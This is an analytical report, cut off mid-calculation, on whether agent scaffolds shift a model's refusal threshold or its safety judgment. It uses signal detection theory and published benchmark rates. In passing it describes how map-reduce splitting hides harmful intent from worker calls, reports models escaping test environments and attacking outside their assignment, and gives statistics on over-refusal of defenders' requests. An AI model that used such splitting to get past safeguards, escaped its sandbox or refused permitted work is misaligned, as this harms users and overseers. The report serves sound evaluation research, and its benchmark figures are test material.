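# Do agent scaffolds change a model's safety judgment or only its refusal threshold?

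## What a refusal threshold is and how it differs from judgment

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called a scaffold. The model by itself takes in text and returns text. The scaffold adds prompts, tools and control code that let the model work through a task in several steps, search the web or run programs. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers test how reliably the models refuse. Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that most of these tests send prompts to the bare model, although deployed models often run inside a scaffold.

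Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests when a tester sends them directly, but 80% when the same requests go through an agent built on that model. The agent may have become worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or it may tell them apart as well as before but refuse all requests less readily, including benign ones. Either change could produce the same drop of 10 percentage points (pp), but the two need different fixes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in how readily the inspectors report a fault, and remedies for that would not work if the inspectors had become worse at spotting faults.

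Signal detection theory separates a model's judgment from its refusal threshold. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception and have since applied it to juries, medical diagnosis and lie detection. Applying it to refusals requires counting how often the model refuses benign requests as well as harmful ones.

### What a scaffold adds

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) note in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that some writers use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before a run starts and "harness" for the software that then executes the run. Because agents rebuild their prompts and tool lists while they run, Gertler and colleagues drop this distinction and use "harness" for everything around the model. This report uses "scaffold" in that wide sense.

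The baseline is the direct call, a single request to the model with no scaffold. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as the limiting case of an agent, which may call the model once and take no outside action. A scaffold can go beyond the direct call in five ways that matter for refusals.

The reasoning-and-acting loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), which added free text to an agent's possible actions so that the model can write down thoughts between actions. The scaffold carries out the action, returns the result as an observation and calls the model again. Gringras's version allowed up to five rounds, but the scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and only about a quarter of the recorded runs contained one. The rest were in effect single calls under a different prompt.

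In Gringras's experiment, the same model writes a response and then acts as its critic. The critic works under a second system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). It checks the response for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content and may then revise it once.

In map-reduce, one call breaks the request into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final "reducer" call combines the answers. In Gringras's version, each worker receives only its own sub-question, while the reducer receives the original request.

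With retrieval, the scaffold searches a document collection or the web for text related to the request and adds what it finds to the model's context before the model answers. The user did not write this text and may never have seen it.

In tool calling, the model writes a structured command and the scaffold executes it, for instance by querying a database or sending an email. A refusal can then show up in what the model writes or in whether the action takes place.

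Each of these scaffolds has its own prompts. Gringras concedes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of an architecture from that of its prompts, so a finding about "critics" applies strictly to one critic with one prompt.

### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

Take two sets of requests, one harmful and one benign, and record what the system does with each. There are four possible outcomes.

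| | System refuses | System complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss (under-refusal) |
| Benign request | False alarm (over-refusal) | Correct compliance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of benign requests that it refuses. These two rates determine the other two, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct compliance is 1 − F. The pair (F, H) is the system's operating point.

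Suppose the system gives every request a score for apparent harm. Benign requests score low on average, but they vary. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process will score higher than one about banana bread. Harmful requests score higher on average but also vary, so a politely worded fraud request might score below the computer question. The two sets of scores form overlapping bell curves, with the benign curve on the left. The system refuses any request that scores above a cut-off. H is the share of the harmful curve above the cut-off, and F is the share of the benign curve above it.

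Moving the cut-off to the left raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and moving it to the right lowers both. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires less overlap between the two bell curves, which moving the cut-off can't change.

Two formulas recover the picture from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two bells. When d′ is zero, the system cannot tell the two sets apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the cut-off lies on the benign side of the midpoint,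 so the system leans toward refusal, and a positive c means it leans toward compliance. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls c the "refusal threshold", which is interchangeable with "criterion".

Because z is infinite at refusal rates of 0 and 1, a system that refuses every harmful request in the test has no finite d′. The common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals in each set and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each refusal rate.

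### Two scaffolds with the same loss

Back to the model that refuses 90% of harmful requests. Suppose that in a direct call it also refuses 30% of benign ones. Then z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524, which gives

d′ = 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81

c = −½(1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38

The model separates the two sets moderately well and leans toward refusal. Two invented scaffolds, A and B, each lower its hit rate to 80%.

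| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Scaffold A | 0.80 | 0.17 | 1.80 | +0.06 |
| Scaffold B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Under scaffold A, the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 17%, and the hit rate falls too. Sensitivity stays the same to within a hundredth, so only the threshold has moved. Per thousand requests of each kind, the system answers 100 more harmful requests and 130 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harmful answers are. Under scaffold B, the system also answers 100 more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, so its sensitivity has fallen.

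B still refuses exactly 30% of benign requests, so its cut-off has not moved relative to them. Its criterion, c, has still changed from −0.38 to −0.16, because c is measured from the midpoint between the harmful and benign bell curves. The harmful curve has moved toward the benign one, and the midpoint has moved half as far. Reading c without d′ is risky because a change like this could be mistaken for a drift toward compliance.

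In both cases, the refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 90% to 80%, so a tester who uses only harmful requests cannot tell A from B. The same 10-point drop could even occur alongside better judgment. If F fell to 5%, d′ would be 2.49, well above its value for the direct call.

Plotting H against F as the cut-off moves from one end of the line to the other produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which contains all the operating points a system can reach while its sensitivity stays fixed. The direct call and scaffold A lie on practically the same curve, and scaffold B lies on a lower one. The area under the curve (AUC) runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one benign request, in which the system would pick out the harmful one. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, the AUC depends only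 on d′, and is 0.90 for the direct call and scaffold A and 0.83 for scaffold B.

Patterns like A and B turn up in real data. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests and sent them to 17 models that accept text and images. The same arithmetic applies here, although a blank image is not a scaffold. With the image attached, one version of LLaVA-1.5 went from refusing 61.8% of the harmful requests to refusing 29.3%, and Pixtral-12B went from 48.2% to 23.8%. Both refused about half as many harmful requests as before. LLaVA's refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%, while Pixtral's barely changed, from 3.6% to 4.2%. Calculated from these published rates, LLaVA's d′ was 1.11 before and 1.12 after, a pure threshold shift, while Pixtral's fell from 1.75 to 1.02.

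The error can also make a system look better than it is. In the same experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests without the image and 96.8% with it, which would look like progress if only harmful requests were tested. But it also refused 74.1% of harmless requests with the image, up from 40.0% without it, and by the same calculation its d′ fell from 1.54 to 1.21.

Reporting one overall accuracy does not show where a model's threshold lies. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two small models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also trained four models on outputs from copies of themselves whose internal activations they had nudged toward acting. This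 training moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity.

The nearest evidence on whether a scaffold would move the threshold (c) or the judgment (d′) concerns system prompts. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed about the same, at 2.36 and 2.41. The kind of prompt also affected d′, but less, and the effect varied from model to model.

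Every scaffold adds prompts, so a reasonable first guess is that scaffolds shift the threshold. But Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their result applies to agents, and they tested the three most advanced models on at most 30 requests each. Some scaffolds also change the user's request, which a system prompt leaves intact.

### The model and the system around it

Suppose a user asks for a marketing campaign for a pill and mentions in the last sentence that the pill is chalk and the buyers will be cancer patients. In a direct call, the model reads the whole request and refuses. A map-reduce scaffold might split the request into three tasks: write a slogan, list websites that older people visit, and draft a page of frequently asked questions. Each worker gets an ordinary office task and does it. The system has then helped with a fraud unless the reducer, which does see the last sentence,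 refuses.

The model's weights are unchanged. So is its judgment, if judgment means how well the model separates harmful from benign requests when it sees the full request. The system as a whole discriminates less well, and an agent's d′ measures the whole system. The rates would look like those of scaffold B. H would fall, but F would stay the same because benign requests contain no incriminating sentence to lose.

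A simple way to check this is to send a worker's sub-question to the model in a direct call. If the model complies as often as it does inside the scaffold, it is responding to that text as it always would, and the problem comes from splitting up the original question.

The system can also do better than the model alone. A critic reviews the draft, and a permission rule can block an action whatever the model has written, which is why Gertler and colleagues list such rules as a separate component of the scaffold. They also cite a finding from OpenAI, whose models broke out of their test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their assignment can fall more than a hundredfold when they run under the company's production scaffold and system prompt instead of its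 research set-up. This figure measures only one kind of error, so we can't tell from it whether the models in the production scaffold were better at recognizing the limits of the assignment or more reluctant to act at all.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts the general point plainly: whoever evaluates an agent is evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that d′ measures how well refusals separate the two sets of requests and is not a direct measure of the ability to recognize harm. This limit applies even in a direct call, because a model could recognize a request as harmful and comply anyway. A uniformly higher bar for refusal would change c, but erratic compliance would lower d′ even if the model still recognized the harm.

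### What the theory takes for granted

The two-bell-curve model greatly simplifies refusals by placing everything that bears on them on a single scale of apparent harm. A scaffold could make a system stricter about chemistry and laxer about fraud, and the two changes would partly cancel in c. Running the same requests through both set-ups provides a partial check. If the scaffold only raises the cut-off, the system should answer the lowest-scoring requests it previously refused and refuse nothing new. If the scaffold causes many new refusals as well as many new answers, and rerunning the direct call doesn't produce as many changes, then something other than the threshold has changed.

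The criterion also reflects every other bias in the response. Dong and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no questions with the wording reversed, so that "no" meant "act". They found that in four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no".

The two distributions should also be normal and equally wide, or d′ will change when only the cut-off moves. A single operating point is not enough to test this, which is a reason not to read much into a small difference in d′ between two systems with very different cut-offs.

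A second simplification is to treat every response as either a refusal or compliance. Across Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, which also included tests of conflicting instructions, about a third of the responses were clarifying questions. Their calculation of d′ counts these as non-refusals, along with full compliance and offers of safer help. That choice is defensible, but how ambiguous responses are classified can greatly affect the results. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict their own refusals and scored the predictions twice, once counting partial refusals as refusals and once not. Accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, which often decline one part of a request and help with another. It changed by only 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 405B, which tends to either refuse or help fully. A scaffold that turned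 full refusals into partial ones would therefore appear to lower H if only full refusals were counted, but not if partial refusals were counted too. Agents' responses are even harder to classify, because an agent can carry out three steps of a task and refuse the fourth.

Finally, someone has to decide which requests are harmful. Anthropic's standard for a good test item is that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. But many of the requests most useful for measuring a threshold lie close to the boundary, where experts are least likely to agree. If the benign set contains requests that a careful person would refuse, each refusal of one counts as a false alarm, and d′ comes out too low for every system in the comparison. A scaffold that made the system more careful with those requests would then appear to reduce the system's discrimination.

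## XSTest, OR-Bench and AgentHarm: tests that count both errors

XSTest, OR-Bench and AgentHarm all include both harmful and benign requests, but they select them in very different ways. On OR-Bench, the choice of benign requests can change one model's d′ from 0.7 to 3.4.

### Where the two sets come from

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. They fall into ten types of 25 each, such as words with two meanings, violence in video games and historical events. The team made 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) has a counterpart about killing a person. There are fewer unsafe questions because each one about discrimination or privacy serves as the contrast to two safe ones. Three team members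 sorted the models' responses by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Two of them read each response, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of the responses, depending on the model.

The models XSTest tested in 2023 are out of date, but two of its comparisons are still useful because they changed only the system prompt, as a scaffold might. XSTest tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, and Mistral 7B with and without a "guardrail" prompt. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the published rates of full refusal, with the usual correction for extreme rates.

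| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 2.99 | −0.42 |
| Llama 2, original prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.74 | −1.06 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.61 | +1.52 |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.44 | +0.08 |

Llama 2's prompt mostly moved the threshold, while Mistral's moved it much further and also raised d′. Mistral's d′ without the prompt, 1.61, is uncertain because it depends on two refusals among 250 safe questions, but it would have been only about 2.2 even if the model had refused none of them. Mistral had deliberately left the model itself unmoderated, so the low d′ may mean that the model seldom acted on the harm it recognized.

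For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, to write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five requests that sound harmful but should be safe. One example used to guide the rewriting changed a question about breaking into a house into a plea from someone who had lost the keys. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The 80,000 that passed make up the benign set, and about 600 of the others make up the toxic set. Cui and colleagues also selected a "Hard-1K" set of about 1,000 benign prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. They used keyword matching to find refusals in the full benign set and GPT-4 to find them in the two smaller sets.

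*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 110 harmful tasks written by hand, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. Varying the amount of detail and adding a hint about the first step brings the total to 440. Each task also has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, ordering a fake passport is paired with reporting a lost passport to a consulate. A model judge reads all the agent's messages to decide whether it refused.

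AgentHarm's benign tasks test whether an agent can do the work. They were written to avoid refusals, and 2024 models almost never refused them, so they are poorly suited to measuring a refusal threshold. When Andriushchenko and colleagues told agents to reason before acting, as in ReAct, GPT-4o's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%. They published no benign refusal rates for this prompt, but even an agent quicker to refuse would probably still carry out a benign task such as reporting a lost passport. If GPT-4o refused none of the 264 benign tasks in either condition, its d′ would rise from about 2.9 to 3.2, and a pure threshold shift would look like better judgment.

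They also found that GPT-4o refused 50.0% of a group of harmful agent tasks but 72.7% of similar requests that needed no tools. This comparison again covers only harmful requests.

Some later studies make more use of AgentHarm's benign tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusal rates for the harmful and benign tasks separately. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also splits refusals by reason, since a model may decline a task only because it lacks the tools for it. Counting these cases as safety refusals inflates H on harmful tasks and F on benign ones.

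### Models that refuse more of everything

Cui and colleagues ran 32 models from eight families on OR-Bench. The models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the hard benign prompts too. The rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models identically. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models achieve safety by over-refusing.

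Differences in threshold would produce this pattern. If all 32 models had the same sensitivity, they would all lie on one ROC curve, and any model with a higher H would also have a higher F. Three successive versions of GPT-3.5-turbo come close to this. d′ and c are again calculated from the published rates.

| | Toxic prompts refused (H) | Hard benign prompts refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
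| GPT-3.5-turbo, first version (2023) | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, second version (2023) | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, third version (2024) | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | +0.42 |
| GPT-4-turbo (2024) | 96.5% | 12.7% | 2.95 | −0.34 |

Between its first and third versions, GPT-3.5-turbo went from refusing most of the hard benign prompts to refusing one in eight. Its d′ hardly changed, because it also became more willing to answer toxic prompts. GPT-4-turbo refused the same share of benign prompts as the third version of GPT-3.5-turbo but 34 percentage points more of the toxic ones, so the two models differ in sensitivity.

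A correlation of 0.89 is therefore compatible with one model having twice the d′ of another. The correlation will be high whenever thresholds vary more than sensitivities do.

The way Cui and colleagues built the hard set may also have strengthened the correlation. They estimate that 1.8% of the prompts that passed moderation are toxic. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a trial on 100 prompts in which the moderators' vote helped to decide the right answer. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard set. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting prompts that several models refused would tend to select the toxic ones. A model that rightly refused them would then score higher on both rates. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set may contain toxic or debatable prompts.

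A comparison between models also can't show how one model changes when a developer adds a scaffold. Cui and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers. GPT-3.5-turbo then refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more benign ones. If those are percentage points, its d′ stayed at about 1.4. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%, which would have raised its d′ from 1.9 to 2.3.

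*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and found the same trade-off in newer models. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and 81.3% of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused 27.4% and 90.9%. The same calculation as before gives a d′ of about 2.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.9 for Qwen2-VL, so Qwen2-VL refused more prompts of both kinds but was worse at telling safe from unsafe.

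The correlation between correct refusal and over-refusal can even be negative. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long agent tasks, averaging 14.7 turns, in which forbidden requests have permitted "safe twins". GPT-5.6 Sol correctly refused in 78% of cases and over-refused in 7%, while Mistral Large 3 correctly refused in 12% and over-refused in 33%. The rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is −0.95.

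A likely reason is that these models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6, differ enormously in how well they track a long task and who has authorized what. When sensitivity varies more than the threshold does, the better models refuse more harmful tasks and fewer benign ones. The figures can't be used to calculate d′, though, because Llama-3.3-70B's rates of benign completion and over-refusal add up to 107%, so they can't be shares of the same set of tasks.

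### What makes a pair fair

The d′ values of 0.7 and 3.4 at the start of this section are for Claude 3 Opus, which refused 98.1% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, 91.0% of the hard benign prompts and 9.0% of the full benign set. Its calculated d′ is 0.73 with the hard prompts and 3.42 with the full set. The third version of GPT-3.5-turbo gets 1.45 and 2.67, so Opus looks much worse than GPT-3.5-turbo with the hard prompts and clearly better with the full set.

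d′ depends on both the system and the test items, so neither ranking is the correct one. Almost any system will get a high d′ when the test pairs blatantly harmful requests with innocuous ones. The hard set was also especially hard for Opus, because Opus was one of the models whose refusals determined which prompts were included.

The same caution applies to Gupta and Tanwisuth, who took their requests from XSTest and from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. Their average d′ of about 2.4 is specific to that combination. Their comparisons between system prompts are more reliable, because each model received the same requests under every prompt. A test of a scaffold likewise needs to use identical items for the direct call and the agent.

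If a test's harmful and benign prompts use different words, a system can separate them without judging harm. In AgentHarm's passport pair, the harmful task mentions the dark web and the benign one mentions a consulate, so a crude keyword filter could tell them apart. That filter would fail on XSTest, where "kill" appears in both safe and unsafe questions. But XSTest's questions are single English sentences, and Cui and colleagues noted in 2024 that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all the safe ones. Once F is close to zero on a test, the test can't show a model becoming more willing to answer.

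For agents, the benign and harmful tasks should also be equally hard to carry out. Otherwise an agent that tries the benign task and fails may look overcautious, and one that tries the harmful task and fails may look safe.

A test needs more items to detect smaller changes. For a system with an H of 90% and an F of 30%, the standard approximation gives d′ a 95% margin of error of about ±0.29 with XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions, and ±0.42 with 100 of each. The invented scaffold B in the previous section lowered d′ by 0.44. That drop is a serious loss of judgment, but it would be hard to distinguish from chance with 100 requests of each kind.

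The proportion of harmful items has no systematic effect on H, F or d′, but it can distort a single accuracy score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* leaderboard scores 26 older models on 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts. Claude 2.1 and Llama-2-70b both get 0.50, the same score as a program that refused everything. If nine-tenths of the prompts had been toxic, that program would have scored 0.90. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which is about judging damaged buildings, also notes that when a test contains many dangerous cases, raising the alarm more readily can increase accuracy even as discrimination gets worse.

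### Paired tasks for agents

In 2026 several groups published tests that pair harmful and benign agent tasks more closely than AgentHarm does. One of them, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), presents matched requests both with and without tools.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these tests for comparing scaffolds. It has four versions of each of 1,000 tasks: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. All four use the same tools and much the same steps, which separates how dangerous a task looks from whether the agent may do it. Human reviewers found that the contrast between the two misleading versions held in 98.0% of the sets of four they checked.

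Yang and colleagues also kept GPT-5.5 fixed and changed what surrounded it. Codex and OpenClaw are complete agent scaffolds, and OpenClaw's instructions push the model to keep acting until the task is done. GuardAgent writes a program that checks tool calls. The "rewriter" is a smaller model that edits the agent's written reasoning before its next action.

| Around GPT-5.5 | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
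|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| Rewriter, untrained | 46.7% | 87.6% |
| Rewriter, trained | 57.8% | 99.5% |

GuardAgent and the untrained rewriter each improved on one measure and got worse on the other, so they look like threshold shifts in opposite directions. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar pattern in DeepSeek's own scaffold, where safe handling rose from 83.6% to 94.3% and completion fell from 55.9% to 45.6%.

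The trained rewriter doubled completion without worsening the result in the last column, which a threshold shift alone could not do. It improved both measures in seven of ten configurations. This is good evidence that an added component can make an agent better at telling permitted work from forbidden work. However, GPT-5.5's safety over all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, so the agent became less safe on some tasks other than the forbidden ones that look routine. Yang and colleagues also trained the rewriter on separate tasks built on the same principle as the test, so it may help less on other kinds of tasks.

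These percentages can't be used to calculate d′, because the benign column counts completed tasks and an agent can fail without refusing. SmolLM3-3B, a very small model, completed 4.6% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, and caution is unlikely to be the main reason it failed the rest. OpenClaw's extra eight points could come from fewer refusals or from better use of tools.

### Requests from people defending networks

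A test can also leave out harmful prompts. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, so every refusal is a false alarm. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and none of the requests about reading logs.

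Saying the work was authorized seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned being on the defending team, taking part in the competition or something similar, and 11.6% of the rest. However, the overall refusal rate implies that only about 135 prompts contained such wording, and students may have been more likely to add it when a request sounded bad.

Campbell and colleagues tried to deal with this by removing the wording, and the refusal rate on the same tasks then fell to 13.7%. But *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes this step as rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If they left the answered prompts alone, the rate could not rise, and some of the drop might have appeared even if they had rerun the refused prompts unchanged.

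If the effect is real, it would matter for agents, whose system prompts often state what they may do, although this study tested only single exchanges. It still wouldn't show whether the models' judgment had changed, because the only rate available is F, the share of defenders' requests that were refused. Attackers claim to be authorized too, and a model that grows suspicious of the claim may also refuse more of their requests. Suppose a model refused 80% of attackers' requests without the claim. If it refused 88% with the claim, a rise in F from 13.7% to 21.8% would be a pure threshold shift. If it refused 95% with the claim, its d′ would have risen, meaning it distinguished attackers from defenders better, but it would have refused defenders just as often.

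## Map-reduce: splitting a request among workers

Map-reduce is named after a method of processing large data sets on many computers at once. In an agent, it splits a request among worker calls, and a reducer call combines their answers.

Gringras ran six models, all current in February 2026, through four safety tests in direct calls and in three scaffolds. Map-reduce changed the scores far more than the other two scaffolds, a critic and a reasoning loop. With map-reduce, the share of responses that counted as safe across the four tests fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, but accuracy on the only test that measures refusals rose from 74.5% to 82.9%. These figures come from the study's October 2026 revision, which uses a model judge instead of keywords to find refusals.

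Nearly all of Meta's Llama 4's accuracy gain on a refusal test came from a more lenient threshold rather than better judgment, based on estimates of d′ and c from the published rates.

### What each call receives

| Call | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting call | The original request and a general prompt for splitting | The test's system prompt |
| Worker | Its own sub-question and the test's system prompt | The original request and the other workers' answers |
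| Reducer | The original request, all the workers' answers and the test's system prompt | |

The splitting prompt is the same for every test, and the model decides how to divide each request. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. The model used three workers in 125 runs, two in 23, and one in the other two. A request that takes one call when sent directly therefore usually took five.

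The models split harmful requests very differently. In a small side experiment with clearly harmful requests, 105 of GPT-5.2's 160 sub-questions asked how one should respond to the request. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote none of these, and 45 of its 165 sub-questions asked directly for facts about the request's topic. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to split the request, and these refusals made up 23 of its 97 "sub-questions".

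A worker asked how to respond to a dangerous request has enough information to recognize the danger, but a worker asked for a single fact may not. The same scaffold code can therefore hide much of the user's intent with one model and little with another.

### Hidden intent and a change of task

Splitting a request can hide its intent from the workers, as in the earlier example of the chalk pills. If the system then complies, H falls but F doesn't, so d′ falls too.

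But the reducer still receives the whole request, so the system complies only if the reducer also fails to refuse it. That could happen if the reducer relies heavily on the workers' answers, for instance because three helpful answers make the request look acceptable.

Refusals could also become rarer without anything being hidden. The reducer gets the same request as a model called directly, plus several finished answers and an instruction to combine them. This looks like an editing job, which a model may be less ready to refuse than a question. The effect would also apply to benign requests, so both H and F would fall, c would rise and d′ would stay about the same. GPT-4o refused AgentHarm's agent tasks less often than similar chat requests. An effect of task-like framing would explain this, but lower sensitivity would explain it equally well.

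Splitting could even improve the system's judgment. For example, a model might split the XSTest question about how to kill a Python process into what a process is and which command stops one. Neither subquestion contains the word "kill", so the workers write ordinary technical answers, which give the reducer evidence that the request has a harmless reading. F would fall while H stayed the same, which would raise d′.

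All of these effects can occur in one system, so an unchanged d′ is not proof that the workers saw everything they needed. A loss from hidden intent and a gain from clearer benign requests could cancel out.

### Where the refusals happen

In the same side experiment, Gringras divided the rate at which workers refused their sub-questions by the rate at which the whole system refused the request. A ratio near 1 means the workers refused about as often as the system did, and a ratio near 0 means nearly all the refusals came from the reducer. The table gives the results for clearly harmful requests. The ratios come from the current revision of the paper, and the underlying rates come from an earlier version.

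| | Workers refuse | System refuses | Ratio | Direct call refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 100.0% | 0.66 | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 85.5% | 0.78 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.1% | 76.4% | 1.29 | 83.6% |

On borderline requests, the ratio was between 0.06 and 0.10 for all three models. If a system refused half of the borderline requests, its workers would have refused only 3% to 5% of the sub-questions.

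This fits the idea that workers can't detect the intent behind a borderline request, while the reducer can and refuses it. But some borderline requests may be objectionable only as a whole, in which case a worker that answers its harmless part has made no mistake. The ratio also includes no benign requests, so it can't show whether the workers judged badly or were just lenient.

The contrast between the two kinds of request is also less reliable because Gringras used keywords to identify refusals of clearly harmful requests but a model judge to identify refusals of borderline ones. GPT-5.2's figure of 98.1% is especially doubtful because most of its workers were answering questions about how to respond. A worker that recommends declining will use the words of a refusal even though it has answered the question.

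Keywords were also misleading when Gringras measured, in the same experiment, how often workers gave away harmful information that the system should have withheld. The keyword method flagged 160 of 407 worker answers. A model judge read those 160 and confirmed only 18, or 4.4% of all the answers. Fifteen came from DeepSeek, three from Opus and none from GPT-5.2. The judge rated all 18 as specific enough to act on, but none as a substantially complete set of instructions. It read only the flagged answers, so it could have missed harmful ones among the rest.

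DeepSeek is the most informative case. Its workers gave out usable information in 9.1% of their answers, yet the full system still refused every clearly harmful request. For that model, on those requests, splitting hid the intent from some workers, and the reducer compensated.

The rates correspond to 55 of these requests per model, so Opus refused eight fewer in the pipeline than in a direct call, and GPT-5.2 refused four fewer. Without benign requests for comparison, these drops could reflect either a lower d′ or a higher c.

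### The refusal test and Llama 4

The main refusal test consists of 125 unsafe and 125 safe questions from XSTest, plus 250 prompts from OR-Bench's hard benign set. Every model received all 500 items in both set-ups.

Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1% (from 214 to 139 of the 375 benign requests), and Llama 4's hit rate fell from 94.4% to 83.2% (from 118 to 104 of the 125 harmful requests). A more lenient threshold would produce both changes, although taken separately the first looks like an improvement and the second like a loss of safety.

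For GPT-5.2, the drop in F means that the cut-off moved about 0.51 standard deviations to the right relative to the benign curve. If nothing else changed, H must have fallen too. For example, a model that refused 97% of harmful requests in a direct call would refuse 91.5% after this shift. If GPT-5.2's H fell by less than the shift alone would cause, its d′ went up.

For Llama 4, the missing false-alarm rates follow from other published figures. Gringras gives the share of safe responses over all 2,617 items and over the 2,117 multiple-choice items, which make up the other three tests. Subtracting one from the other leaves the 500 items of the refusal test. In the direct call:

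All items: 67.0% of 2,617 = 1,753 safe responses

Multiple choice: 63.4% of 2,117 = 1,342

Refusal test: 1,753 − 1,342 = 411 of 500, or 82.2%

Of those 411 correct responses, 118 were refusals of harmful requests. The other 293 were answers to benign requests, so Llama 4 refused 82 of the 375 benign requests and F was 21.9%.

The same steps for map-reduce use 67.9% and 62.4%:

Refusal test: 1,777 − 1,321 = 456 of 500, or 91.2%

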